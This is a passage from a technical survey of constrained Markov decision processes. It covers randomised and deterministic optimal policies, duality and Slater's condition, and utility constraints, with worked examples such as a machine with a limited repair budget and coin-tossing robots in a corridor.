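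Suppose the agent gets 1 point per step at the base and a fixed number of points per step in each region. If one region gives more points than the other, the agent never visits the one that gives fewer. If both give the same number and it is less than 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can and spends only half its time in the two regions combined. If that number is more than 1, the agent can stay in one region forever. If it is exactly 1, every policy earns the same number of points. No choice of points makes the agent prefer the correct policy to all others, even though the problem has no duality gap. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the task by continuing to adjust the multipliers while the policy is in use.

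### Randomising at every step or only once

Since no value of the multiplier singles out the right policy for the machine, the solution has to combine the two extremes. The linear program does this by randomising at every step. One can instead choose at random once, before the run starts, going fast throughout with probability 0.483 and slowly throughout otherwise. The expected cost is then 0.483 × 3.10 ≈ 1.5, and the expected return is again 64.33.

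*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* describes another type of optimal policy, which randomises only during an initial period and is deterministic and stationary afterwards. For the machine, one such policy goes fast whenever the machine is running in the first five steps. If the machine is running at the sixth step, the policy goes fast with probability 0.953, and from the seventh step on it always goes slowly. Feinberg and Shwartz find these policies more appealing than randomised stationary ones because they need only a limited amount of randomisation in any run, whereas a randomised stationary policy may have to draw a random number at infinitely many steps.

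| Policy for the machine | Expected return | Expected cost | Standard deviation of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Always fast | 68.97 | 3.10 | 0.60 |
| Fast with probability 0.392 at every step | 64.33 | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| One draw at the start, fast with probability 0.483 | 64.33 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| Fast at first, slow from the seventh step | 64.33 | 1.50 | 0.53 |

The last three policies solve the constrained problem equally well, but their costs have different distributions, as with the coin-tossing robots in the corridor. The expected excess of the cost over 1.5 is about 0.78 with one random draw at the start and below 0.33 with a draw at every step. Moghimi and Ávila Pires warn of solutions that combine rare disasters with needless caution the rest of the time.

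One draw at the start is still useful because each run then follows a deterministic policy, which is easier to inspect and to explain to the machine's operator. If a thousand machines share a repair budget, the owner can set 483 to fast and 517 to slow, and no machine needs to randomise.

### How much randomisation a problem needs

The geometry of linear programs explains why the limits determine how much randomisation is necessary. The occupancy measures that satisfy the balance equations form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at one of the corners, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of equations.

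Without a cost limit, there is one balance equation per state, so a corner has at most as many positive variables as there are states. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one action with positive occupancy, and therefore has exactly one. The corners are thus the deterministic stationary policies, which is why an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic solution.

Each cost limit cuts the polytope and can create new corners where one more variable may be positive. This explains Feinberg and Shwartz's bound of M extra actions for M limits, which they proved even for countably many states. The machine has two states and one limit, and the occupancies of "fast", "slow" and "repair" are all positive at the optimum.

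Similarly, a policy that randomises only once needs to mix at most M + 1 deterministic stationary policies, because the new corners lie on edges or faces of the original polytope. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) prove this in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* for undiscounted total costs in processes that can end. Some policies may keep the process going forever, as long as they are not optimal. This setting includes discounted problems, because 1 − γ can be treated as the probability that the process ends after each step. Altman gives a linear program that computes the mixture.

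Often fewer deterministic policies are needed, because limits that do not bind at the optimum do not count. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves that, for long-run average costs, r + 1 deterministic policies suffice if the binding limits span r dimensions. For example, if a problem has ten limits and only two independent ones bind, a mixture of three policies is enough.

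### Dependence on the starting state

Suppose the machine starts in the broken state and the limit is still 1.5. The first repair immediately uses up 1 of the limit. The balance equations now give an expected cost of 1 + 0.45x and an expected return of 54 + 1.3x, so x can be at most 1.11. The optimal probability of going fast falls from 0.392 to 0.131, and the expected return is 55.44. With the old probability, the expected cost would be 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, well above the limit.

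Dynamic programming works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones, which relies on a single policy being optimal from every state. Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, notes that this principle fails in general under constraints, so approximation methods built on it do not carry over. Whether a limit can be met may also depend on the starting state. A machine that starts in the running state can meet a limit of 0.8, but one that starts broken exceeds it with the first repair.

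*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) shows how to reuse a dual solution when the starting distribution μ changes. This saves computation when there are many starting distributions, because the linear program need not be solved again for each one. The distribution μ appears in the dual's objective but not in its inequalities, so an old solution (W, λ) still satisfies them. Evaluating Σ μ(s) W(s) + λb with the new μ therefore gives an upper bound on the new optimal return.

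For the machine, the old solution has W(running) = 60, W(broken) = 51.11 and λ = 2.89. The bound for a broken start is 51.11 + 2.89 × 1.5 = 55.44, which is the exact optimum because "fast" and "slow" tie at the same multiplier from both starts. Tercan and Ozay compared the dual bound with one based on the solution's sensitivity to small changes and one based on the concavity of the optimal value. The dual bound was the tightest in their experiments. However, it gives no lower bound and does not show when a limit has become impossible to meet. With a broken start, a limit of 0.8 cannot be met, but the dual bound still gives a maximum return of 53.42.

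### When randomising is forbidden

Some applications cannot tolerate random behaviour. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions a website where a die roll decides what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability and makes decisions hard to explain. Recording the random seed would make the choices reproducible but would not resolve those objections.

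Banning randomisation can lower the expected return. The machine has only two deterministic stationary policies, and the one that stays within the limit always goes slowly, so the ban lowers the expected return by 4.33. In other problems, no deterministic policy satisfies the limits. In an example from *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026), a single choice between left and right determines which of two costs the agent incurs from then on. With γ = 0.9, going left gives expected costs of 9 and 0, and going right gives 0 and 9. If each cost has a limit of 5, both choices break one of the limits, but choosing with a fair coin gives an expected cost of 4.5 for each.

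The ban also makes the problem much harder to solve. Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding the best deterministic policy under expected-cost constraints is NP-hard, because a special case is deciding whether a network of one-way roads has a *Hamiltonian cycle*, a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

The puzzle becomes a decision process whose states are the towns and whose actions are the roads out of each town. The traveller starts at home and earns 1 on every departure from home. With γ = 1/2, a traveller who gets back home every m steps earns 1/(1 − 2⁻ᵐ) in total. For five towns, an upper and a lower limit together require the total to be exactly 32/31. Under a deterministic policy, only a traveller who returns every five steps earns this amount. Such a traveller cannot pass through the same town twice before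 getting home, since the route would then repeat forever without reaching home. A return after five steps therefore means visiting all five towns once, so a deterministic policy that satisfies both limits exists exactly when the cycle does.

Randomised policies avoid the difficulty because they can have an expected value of 32/31 without a round trip. For example, a traveller could follow a short loop that returns every two steps, worth 4/3, with probability 3/31, and otherwise take a route that never returns, worth 1. The linear program finds such mixtures quickly, but they do not help solve the puzzle.

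Chang (2023), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, points out that linear programming and saddle-point methods fail when only deterministic policies are allowed. Chang studies a stricter constraint, under which the new policy may not have a higher expected cost than a given reference policy from *any* starting state. One can then build a set of permitted actions for each state, such that every policy choosing from these sets satisfies the constraint, and use ordinary dynamic programming to find the best of these policies. A better policy may exist outside the sets. Chang's algorithms can search there too, but they guarantee only a local optimum.

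Finding exact solutions is NP-hard, but near-optimal ones are easier to find. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* presents an approximation scheme whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the required accuracy. The scheme handles both limits on expected costs and limits that must hold in every run, and it settles questions that had been open for almost 25 years.

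Different discount factors cause similar trouble even when randomisation is allowed. An occupancy measure is defined for a single discount factor γ, so the linear program works only if the reward and all the costs use the same one. A company might, however, want to discount profits at 10% a year but environmental damage at 1%. Feinberg showed that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard if the objective is a weighted sum of totals with different discount factors. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Feinberg's results also imply that deciding whether any policy meets all the limits can be NP-hard when each limit has its own discount factor.

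### Very large and continuous state spaces

The linear program has a variable for every state-action pair. A model with ten features that each take ten values has ten billion states, and a model with an unbounded queue or a continuous temperature has infinitely many. In such cases, one has to solve a smaller model and show that its solution is close to that of the original.

*Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* deals with models that have countably many states, such as the possible lengths of a queue. It formulates a linear program with infinitely many variables and gives two finite approximations whose optimal values and policies converge to those of the original problem. Sometimes the infinite model is easier to solve, so the paper also uses the optimal policy for queues of unlimited length to construct a nearly optimal priority rule for several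 queues of limited length.

For continuous states, Saldi lays a grid over the state space so that every state is within 1/n of a grid point. Each state is assigned to its nearest grid point, and the rewards and transition probabilities of a grid point are averages over the states assigned to it. As n grows, the optimal value of the grid model converges to that of the original model, provided the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are continuous and some policy stays strictly within every limit.

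Getting a good *policy* from the grid model requires a stronger condition than getting the values to converge. A small change in the state or action must cause only a small change in the probability of every set of next states. Suppose a motor's next temperature is a fixed function of its current temperature and speed. A slightly higher speed changes the next temperature only slightly, which is enough for the values to converge. But the probability of the original next temperature drops from 1 to 0, so the stronger condition fails. Random disturbances that spread the next temperature over a range can restore the stronger condition.

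Saldi notes that earlier work on grids for constrained problems proved only that the values converge. This is a serious gap under a constraint, because a policy that exactly meets the limit on the grid may exceed it in the original model. The main practical obstacle is still the grid's size, since the number of points needed for a given spacing grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

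So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are known exactly. In a *robust* constrained process, they can lie anywhere in a given set, and the policy must maximise its worst-case return while meeting its limits for every choice in the set. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, prove that strong duality can fail in such a process, using a counterexample with only two states.

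The agent starts at home and earns 1 for each step there. Going out succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and an agent that gets out returns home at the next step. The discounted number of steps spent outside must be at least ρ, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. If the agent knew the probability, the discounted steps at home and outside would always add up to 2. Every policy's totals would then lie on a straight line between those for staying at home and those for going out whenever possible, and a linear program would solve the problem.

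When the probability that going out succeeds is uncertain, the two requirements have different worst cases. The worst case for the requirement on steps at home is that going out usually succeeds, while for the requirement on steps outside it is that going out usually fails. The two totals therefore come from different models, so they are not linear functions of a single occupancy measure, and the straight line becomes a curve.

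For ρ = 0.1, the best stationary policy tries to go out with probability 0.42 and guarantees a return of 1.727, while the formulas of Ma and colleagues give a dual value of 1.755. Because of this small gap, a multiplier no longer certifies the best stationary policy, and the two ways of randomising are no longer equivalent. An agent that randomises once at the start, choosing with probability 0.45 to try to go out at every opportunity and otherwise never to try, guarantees a return of 1.755 and still meets the requirement. The gap in this example comes from restricting the agent to stationary policies. Ma and colleagues mention other work that proves strong duality for robust constrained problems using a different set of policies.

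Uncertainty alone does not cause the failure. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, without constraints, a form of strong duality holds and stationary policies are optimal if the set of possible models is compact and convex and the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in other states. Adding constraints means that the return and each limit can have different worst-case models, so the agent may face several worst cases instead of one.

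Ma and colleagues propose an algorithm without multipliers. At each iteration, it estimates the worst-case return and the worst-case value of every constraint. If a constraint is violated, it changes the policy to improve that constraint. If all hold, it records the policy and tries to increase the return. After T iterations, the gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but only down to an error that grows with the size of the set of possible models. Ma and colleagues added this error term after a discussion during peer review exposed a mistake in their original proof.

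## When a best policy exists under utility constraints

A constrained problem can have policies that meet its limit but no best one among them. Suppose that in the corridor a fast step now earns 1 and causes one bump, a slow step earns nothing and causes none, and γ = 1/2. The return then equals the total cost. If the total cost of every run must stay *below* 1, the robot can wait for one step and then drive fast for n steps, which returns 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Adding another fast step always improves the return, but driving fast forever after the wait brings the total cost to exactly 1 and breaks the limit. If the limit allows a total cost of *at most* 1, driving fast forever after the wait is optimal.

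In their 2006 companion paper on semi-Markov processes, Kadota and colleagues give conditions that rule out such failures. They treat the constrained problem as a game between a policy and Lagrange multipliers, and prove that the game has a saddle point. *Discounted Markov decision processes with utility constraints* probably uses the same argument, since both papers cite *On Fan's minimax theorem* by Borwein and Zhuang, which concerns the central step of that argument.

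The companion paper does not discount rewards, but its runs end at a random time. A suitable random end has the same effect as discounting on expected totals, but not on utilities. For example, with a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, the discounted return is always 10, while the undiscounted total up to a random end has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 9.5. The discounted version of the argument therefore also needs the results on discounted returns that Kadota and colleagues proved in 1995.

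### From policies to distributions

A history-dependent policy is a complicated object, because it gives action probabilities for every possible history. But the objective and the constraints depend only on how likely each pair of totals (G, C) is. Write F for the joint distribution of G and C under a policy, and Φ for the set of all distributions that some policy can produce from the given start. The problem is then to

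maximise E_F[f(G,C)] over all F in Φ, subject to E_F[gᵢ(G,C)] ≤ 0 for every i,

where E_F is the average under F. The companion paper does the same with the elapsed time and the total reward in place of G and C.

Unlike the occupancy measure, F distinguishes the two coin-tossing robots in the original corridor. For the robot that tosses once, F gives probability 1/2 to (10, 0) and 1/2 to (30, 10). For the robot that tosses at every step, F spreads over many values around (20, 5).

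The set Φ is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in Φ is also in Φ. One can produce the average by choosing at random, before the run, between the policies that produce the two distributions. A policy as defined here has no record of this draw, but it can use the history instead. After each history, it averages the two policies' action probabilities, weighting each policy by the probability that it was drawn, given that history. In the corridor, the first action shows which policy was drawn, so the robot picks its first speed at random and then repeats it. No stationary policy can do this, and the distributions that stationary policies produce do not form a convex set.

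The set Φ is also *compact* in the weak topology, which means that every sequence in Φ has a subsequence that converges weakly to a member of Φ. A sequence of distributions converges weakly if the average of every bounded continuous function converges.

The existence of a best policy is fairly easy to explain when there are finitely many actions and countably many states. There are then only countably many finite histories, so any sequence of policies has a subsequence along which the probability of every action after every history converges. The limits define a policy that behaves almost like the late members of the subsequence over the first N steps. If rewards lie between 0 and M, later steps change the return by at most γᴺM/(1−γ), which is tiny for large N. The 1995 paper also allows any compact set of actions, such as all speeds from zero to some maximum, if rewards and transition probabilities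 depend continuously on the action.

Without discounting, compactness can fail. Suppose an agent can wait any number of steps before stopping, and stopping after n steps earns n/(n+1). Stopping later always earns more, and as n grows, the distribution of the return approaches a guaranteed return of 1. No policy produces that distribution, because an agent that waits forever earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, stopping after n steps gives a discounted return of 0.9ⁿ × n/(n+1), which is highest at n = 3, so a best policy exists.

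### A game against the multipliers

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraints in one number:

L(F,λ) = E_F[f(G,C) − λ₁g₁(G,C) − λ₂g₂(G,C) − …], with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

For fixed multipliers, L is the average of a single function of the totals, so it is linear in the distribution F: its value at a mixture of two distributions is the average of its values at each, weighted as in the mixture. For a fixed distribution, L is a constant plus a linear function of the multipliers. Adding a limit on the variance would make L nonlinear in F.

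Suppose one player chooses F to make L large, and then another chooses λ to make it small. If F violates a constraint, the λ-player can make L as low as they like by raising that constraint's multiplier. If F satisfies every constraint, the λ-player can do no better than set all multipliers to zero, which leaves L equal to E_F[f]. The highest L the F-player can guarantee is therefore V, the value of the constrained problem.

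Now suppose the λ-player moves first. The F-player then solves an unconstrained problem and obtains D(λ), the maximum of L(F,λ) over Φ. The dual value is the lowest possible D(λ). Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the dual value is at least V. Strong duality holds if the dual value equals V.

*Fan's minimax theorem* gives conditions under which the order of moves does not matter. Bachir (2024), in *Some new minimax theorems for generalized convexity*, states them for general sets. One player's set must be compact, and L must be semicontinuous (a weak form of continuity) in that player's choice. For any two choices and any weights, each player must also have a third choice that does at least as well as the weighted average of the two, whatever the opponent does. In Φ, the mixture of the two distributions is such a choice.

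The theorem needs only one of the two sets to be compact, which is essential here because multipliers can be arbitrarily large. Von Neumann's original theorem, as given by Borwein (2014) in *A Very Complicated Proof of the Minimax Theorem*, requires both sets to be compact. If neither set is compact, the order of play can matter a great deal. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Whoever moves second can win, and randomising barely helps the first player, because the second can name a number larger than nearly all those the first is likely to name.

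Convexity matters too, because without it the constrained and dual values can differ. If the owner may use only the machine's two deterministic stationary policies, the constrained value is 60, but the dual value is still 64.33. Linearity fails in the robust problem of Ma and colleagues, where the return and the constraint can have different worst cases.

Borwein and Zhuang gave a short proof of Fan's theorem using *separation*. With one constraint, each policy can be plotted as a point, with E[g] on the horizontal axis and E[f] on the vertical axis. Because Φ is convex, these points form a convex region. No policy lies in the area where E[g] ≤ 0 and E[f] > V, since it would meet the constraint and do better than V. The two regions are convex and do not overlap, so a straight line separates them, and the slope of this line is the multiplier. If the only such line is vertical, its slope is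 infinite and no multiplier exists.

### Slater's condition and the saddle point

Slater's condition requires that some policy satisfy E[gᵢ] < 0 for every constraint. In the picture, that policy is a point strictly to the left of the vertical axis, which rules out a vertical line.

The condition also limits how large the multipliers can be. Suppose a policy has an expected utility of f₀ and meets every constraint with a margin of at least m. For this policy, L is at least f₀ + m(λ₁ + λ₂ + …), so D(λ) grows without bound as the multipliers grow. The multipliers that minimise D(λ) therefore lie in a bounded region:

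λ₁ + λ₂ + … ≤ (V − f₀)/m.

For the machine with a limit of 1.5 repairs, always going slowly returns 60 with a margin of 1.5. The owner may not know V yet, but V cannot exceed 68.97, the best return without a limit. The multiplier is therefore at most (68.97 − 60)/1.5 = 5.98. Its actual value is 2.89. For long-run average rewards, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a bound based on the same margin. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this kind of bound to restrict the search for multipliers to a bounded set, which does not change the optimal value.

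Let λ* be multipliers that minimise D(λ), and F* a distribution that gives the F-player the best guaranteed result. Since the two values are equal, every F in Φ and every λ ≥ 0 satisfy

L(F,λ*) ≤ L(F*,λ*) ≤ L(F*,λ).

This is the saddle point. The right-hand inequality implies that F* satisfies every constraint, because otherwise a large multiplier on a violated constraint would make the right side smaller than the middle. Setting λ = 0 on the right shows that the sum of the terms λᵢ*E_F*[gᵢ] is at least zero. None of these terms can be positive, so each is zero. This property, called *complementary slackness*, means that any constraint with a positive multiplier holds with equality at the optimum.

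As a result, L(F*,λ*) equals E_F*[f]. Any other distribution F that satisfies the constraints has E_F[f] ≤ L(F,λ*), and by the left-hand inequality L(F,λ*) is at most E_F*[f]. So F* is optimal. Because F* belongs to Φ, some policy produces it, and that policy solves the constrained problem.

### Existence without a multiplier

An optimal policy can exist without Slater's condition, which Kadota and colleagues assume in their existence result. In *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018) prove existence for limits on expected totals without using multipliers. The policies that satisfy the limits correspond to a closed subset of a compact set. That subset is therefore compact, so a suitable objective reaches its maximum there. They need Slater's condition only to describe the solution as a mixture of deterministic policies.

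The same reasoning works for utility constraints on Φ. If the discounted totals are bounded and the functions f and gᵢ are semicontinuous in the right direction, an optimal policy exists whenever at least one policy meets the limits. The argument also covers infinitely many constraints, as in a stochastic-dominance constraint on the total cost. It extends to a limit on the conditional value-at-risk of the total cost because one can optimise F and the threshold t together, and only a bounded range of thresholds is relevant.

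Multipliers are harder to guarantee for conditional value-at-risk. For the version applied to single steps, Lee and colleagues prove strong duality at each fixed t where Slater's condition holds. To optimise over t as well, they assume the condition holds across a range of t that includes the best value. They note that earlier methods for limiting the conditional value-at-risk of the return had not established a meaningful relation between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version.

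Slater's condition always fails when the limit on the expected excess is zero, because the excess is never negative and so no policy can have an expected excess below zero. An optimal policy still exists if some policy never exceeds b, but whether it has a multiplier depends on the problem.

In the original corridor with b = 5, it does. Each further unit of cost earns 2, so with any multiplier of 2 or more, the robot gains nothing by exceeding the limit.

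Suppose a robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1 for a single trip. The trip gives reward v and has cost b + v². The excess over b is v², so a limit of zero on the excess permits only v = 0. With a multiplier λ of at least 1/2, the robot maximises v − λv² by choosing v = 1/(2λ). Raising λ brings the speed closer to zero, but no finite λ makes it zero, so there is no saddle point. Strong duality still holds because the dual value approaches the constrained value as λ grows.

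Moghimi and Ávila Pires avoid the problem by allowing an expected excess of up to a small tolerance ε. Any policy that never exceeds b then meets the constraint with a margin of ε. They say the tolerance also helps when an algorithm's estimate of the distribution of the totals is imperfect. But a very small tolerance may require a very large multiplier. In the single-trip example, the best speed is √ε and the multiplier is 1/(2√ε). A tolerance of 0.01 gives a speed of 0.1 and a multiplier of 5, while a tolerance of 0.0001 gives a speed of 0.01 and a multiplier of 50.

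### Which actions an optimal policy takes

The saddle point also describes what an optimal policy does at each step. For given multipliers, the combined utility of a run is f − λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂ − …. An action is *λ-optimal* if it maximises the expected combined utility, given the current state and running total and assuming the best possible later actions. (The companion paper prints a minimum in the corresponding equation, but its definitions require a maximum.) With discounting, the set of λ-optimal actions also depends on the time, because rewards from step t onwards are weighted by γᵗ.

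By the characterisation theorem, a policy that meets the constraints is optimal if and only if, for some λ ≥ 0, it satisfies complementary slackness and, with probability one, takes only λ-optimal actions.

Take the original corridor again, with b = 5 and a permitted expected excess of ε = 1. The multiplier is 2, because each unit of excess earns 2. Apart from a constant, the combined utility is

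10 + 2C − 2 max(C − 5, 0),

which rises until C reaches 5 and then stays at 20. Driving fast is therefore always λ-optimal. Driving slowly is λ-optimal only if the total cost can still reach 5 afterwards. A robot that has driven slowly for the first six steps can still add at most 5.31. A seventh slow step would reduce this to 4.78, so the robot must now drive fast. Once its running total has reached 5, either speed is λ-optimal.

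Many policies take only such actions. A robot that always drives fast is one example, but its expected excess of 5 violates the limit. A robot that brings its total cost to exactly 5 meets the limit and returns 20, but it leaves the whole tolerance unused while the multiplier is positive, so complementary slackness fails. A robot that brings its total cost to exactly 6 satisfies every condition and achieves the optimal return of 22. Another optimal robot brings its total cost to 5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise drives fast throughout. The theorem does not distinguish between these two optimal policies, although their worst costs are 6 and 10.

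Kadota and colleagues do not repeat Slater's condition in the characterisation theorem, but the direction from optimality to λ-optimality requires it or some substitute. In the single-trip example with a limit of zero, v = 0 is optimal but not λ-optimal for any λ.

The other direction depends on continuity. In the 1995 paper, Kadota and colleagues prove that for a continuous utility of the discounted return, any policy that always takes optimal actions is optimal overall. Suppose instead that the utility is discontinuous, equal to 1 if the agent ever earns anything and 0 otherwise, and that the agent can collect a reward at any step. Postponing by one step never lowers the best achievable utility, so it is always an optimal action, but an agent that always postpones earns nothing. Under a continuous utility, rewards in the distant future barely matter, so postponing can be optimal at every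 step only if always postponing is an optimal policy.

### Utilities that jump

The existence result assumes that the objective f is upper semicontinuous and each constraint function gᵢ is lower semicontinuous, which is weaker than continuity. A function is *lower semicontinuous* if its value at each point is no higher than the values it approaches nearby, and *upper semicontinuous* if its value is no lower. The companion paper assumes lower semicontinuity throughout because it minimises its objective.

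If a sequence of distributions converges and gᵢ is lower semicontinuous, E[gᵢ] under the limit distribution is no higher than any value it approaches along the sequence. Policies that meet the constraint therefore cannot converge to one that violates it. Such a violation occurs in the opening example, where policies with total costs below 1 converge to one with a total cost of 1.

The mean, the expected excess and the exponential function are continuous, so they cause no difficulty. A chance constraint uses a function that marks a breach, and this function jumps at the threshold b. The theorem applies if a breach means C > b, because the function is then 0 at b, but not if a breach means C ≥ b, because the function is then 1 at b. A designer who wants costs strictly below b can lower the limit slightly and allow costs equal to the new limit.

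For an objective, the directions are reversed. The theorem covers maximising the probability that the return is at least a target, but not the probability that it exceeds the target. Minimising the probability that the return is at or below a target is equivalent to the second objective, so the theorem doesn't cover it either. A best policy may still exist in such a problem, but proving it takes a different argument.

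### How much bounded rewards matter

When rewards are bounded, the discounted return stays within a fixed range. A lower semicontinuous function has a minimum on such a range, so rare, extreme outcomes cannot invalidate the limits in the proof.

The companion paper's model lacks this protection because its runs can be arbitrarily long. Suppose each attempt to climb a ladder by one rung ends the run with probability 1/2. From rung k, an agent can leave the ladder and collect a reward of k/(k+1) at each of the next 2ᵏ steps, after which the run ends. The agent reaches rung k with probability 1/2ᵏ, so its expected total reward from planning to leave there is k/(k+1), and a higher rung is always better. An agent that never leaves the ladder earns nothing, so no policy is optimal.

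This example satisfies the companion paper's general assumptions. Each reward is below 1, and the average run lasts fewer than four steps under every policy. The gap in the proof is its claim that the Lagrangian is upper semicontinuous, which does not follow for functions that are unbounded below. Kadota and colleagues also give a stronger condition that excludes the ladder, requiring every state to have at least some fixed chance of the run ending within a fixed number of steps.

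For expected totals, Feinberg and colleagues allow even individual rewards to be unbounded, as in models of investment and economic growth. They require the contributions of late steps and of very large rewards to shrink to zero at a common rate for all policies. The requirement on late steps is met if an upper bound on the rewards grows on average by at most a factor δ per step, with γδ < 1. With γ = 0.9, the bound may therefore grow by less than about 11% per step. If the payment for stopping in the waiting example grew by a further factor of 1/0.9 per step, this extra growth would exactly cancel the discounting, and waiting longer would again always be better.

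### What the theorem leaves open

The existence theorem does not show how to find the multipliers. With a single constraint, one could in principle search for λ by repeatedly halving an interval, because D(λ) is convex and Slater's condition provides an upper bound. For the machine, ten halvings of the interval from 0 to 5.98 would locate λ to within 0.006. But under a utility constraint, each evaluation of D(λ) requires solving an unconstrained problem in which the best action depends on the running total. And, as with the machine, even the exact multiplier may not single out a policy that meets the limit.

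The theorem also allows the optimal policy to depend on the history. Unconstrained problems with exponential utility are an exception. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite Jaquette's proof that, for finite models, some optimal policy is stationary from some step on. This result does not generally hold under constraints. If f is linear and g is exponential, the combined utility f − λg is neither, and the total earned so far can change which action is best.

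An optimal policy may also need to randomise. For expected totals, Feinberg and colleagues show that a deterministic stationary policy is enough if every individual starting state and next state has probability zero and the rewards meet some further conditions. The randomness of the state then replaces randomisation by the policy. For example, a controller that measures a continuously varying temperature could base its choice on the later decimal places of the reading.

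The theorem assumes that some policy meets the limits but gives no way to check this. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, address both this question and the search for a multiplier in the special case of a limit on the probability of ever leaving a safe set. They add to the state a record of whether the run has been safe so far, and define a cost of 1 at the first violation only. Each run's total cost is then 0 or 1, so the expected total equals the probability of ever leaving the safe set.

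For some systems, a simple bound shows that the limit is achievable. Suppose a controller can halve the mean squared distance from a target at every step, starting from 1, and the system leaves the safe set only if the squared distance reaches 100. By Markov's inequality, the probability of being outside the safe set is at most 1% at the start, 0.5% one step later, and so on, so the probability of ever leaving is at most 2%. This holds even if the disturbances are unbounded.

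Cordiano and colleagues prove strong duality for their problem and give an algorithm that alternates between solving the unconstrained problem and adjusting the multiplier. Under their assumptions, the algorithm converges to a deterministic policy on the enlarged state that is optimal and meets the limit. For general utility constraints, Moghimi and Ávila Pires list the corresponding guarantees as an open question.

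## Computing a policy that reacts to its running total

Once the multipliers are fixed, a problem with utility constraints reduces to maximising one expected utility, u = f − λg. The best action can depend on the *running total*, the reward or cost accumulated so far. Dynamic programming can handle this dependence if the state includes the running total.

### Two rounds with a cost limit

Suppose an agent chooses an action in each of two rounds, with γ = 0.5. In each round, a risky action earns 4 and causes a cost of 4 with probability 1/2, while a safe action earns 1 and causes no cost. The state does not record what happened in the first round. The limit on the total cost is b = 4, and the expected excess over this limit must be zero.

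Amounts in the second round count half, so the total cost is 6 if both rounds cause a cost and at most 4 otherwise. An agent that ignores the first cost therefore cannot take the risky action twice. Its best policy is to take the risk in the first round and then play safe, which returns 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. An agent that keeps track of its cost can take the second risk whenever the first round was free. This returns

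4 + 0.5 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 4) = 5.25,

and the total cost never exceeds 4.

### The optimality equation for a general utility

In longer problems, an equation that links each step to the next can find such policies. Let y be the discounted reward earned before step t. The agent is in state s, takes action a and moves to state s′. The return of the whole run is then

G = y + γᵗ r(s,a) + γᵗ⁺¹ G′,

where G′ is the return from s′ onwards, discounted as if a new run started there. From s′ on, the agent can influence only G′. Whatever it does, the distribution of G′ belongs to Φ(s′), the set of return distributions that policies can produce from s′. The best expected utility after the move is therefore

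Vₜ₊₁(s′, y + γᵗ r(s,a)) = max over F in Φ(s′) of E_F[u(y + γᵗ r(s,a) + γᵗ⁺¹ G′)].

This maximum exists because u is continuous and Φ(s′) is compact. Averaging over the next state and choosing the best action gives the optimality equation:

Vₜ(s,y) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s,a) Vₜ₊₁(s′, y + γᵗ r(s,a)).

Kadota and colleagues derived this equation in a slightly different form in 1995. They showed that under an optimal policy, the expected utility of the whole run equals the average of the right-hand side at every step t. If the expected utility were lower than that average at some step, the agent could do better by changing its action there.

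The equation describes an ordinary decision process with a larger state, made up of s, y and t. The only reward comes at the end of the run and equals u of the final total. If u depends on both the return and the total cost, y is a pair of numbers.

For a linear utility, u(x) = x, the right-hand side becomes

y + γᵗ max over a of {r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s,a) W(s′)},

where W(s′) is the highest expected return from s′. The total so far adds the same amount to every option, and γᵗ multiplies every option by the same factor. Neither changes which action is best, so the policy needs to know only the current state.

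For the exponential utility, u(x) = −exp(−θx), the score of action a is

−exp(−θy) × exp(−θγᵗ r(s,a)) × Σ p(s′ | s,a) min over F in Φ(s′) of E_F[exp(−θγᵗ⁺¹ G′)].

The running total drops out again, because exp(−θy) is the same for every action. But γᵗ stays inside the exponentials, which gives the shrinking risk aversion θγᵗ described in the background section.

Suppose an agent with θ = 1 and γ = 0.9 chooses at every step between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 3 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble is better when θγᵗ is below 0.481, so the agent should take the sure payment in the first seven steps and the gamble after that.

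This final switch illustrates the earlier result that finite models with an exponential utility have an optimal policy that is stationary from some step on. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, found several steps of the original proof hard to verify and gave a new one. Their equation takes the risk aversion as an argument and multiplies it by the discount factor at each step. They prove that a single stationary policy is optimal for every sufficiently small degree of risk aversion. Discounting eventually brings the risk aversion at step t, θγᵗ, into this range.

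Most other utilities require the running total. Marthe and colleagues proved in 2024 that dynamic programming without it can optimise only linear and exponential utilities, even with no discounting and a fixed number of steps.

### The two rounds with some excess allowed

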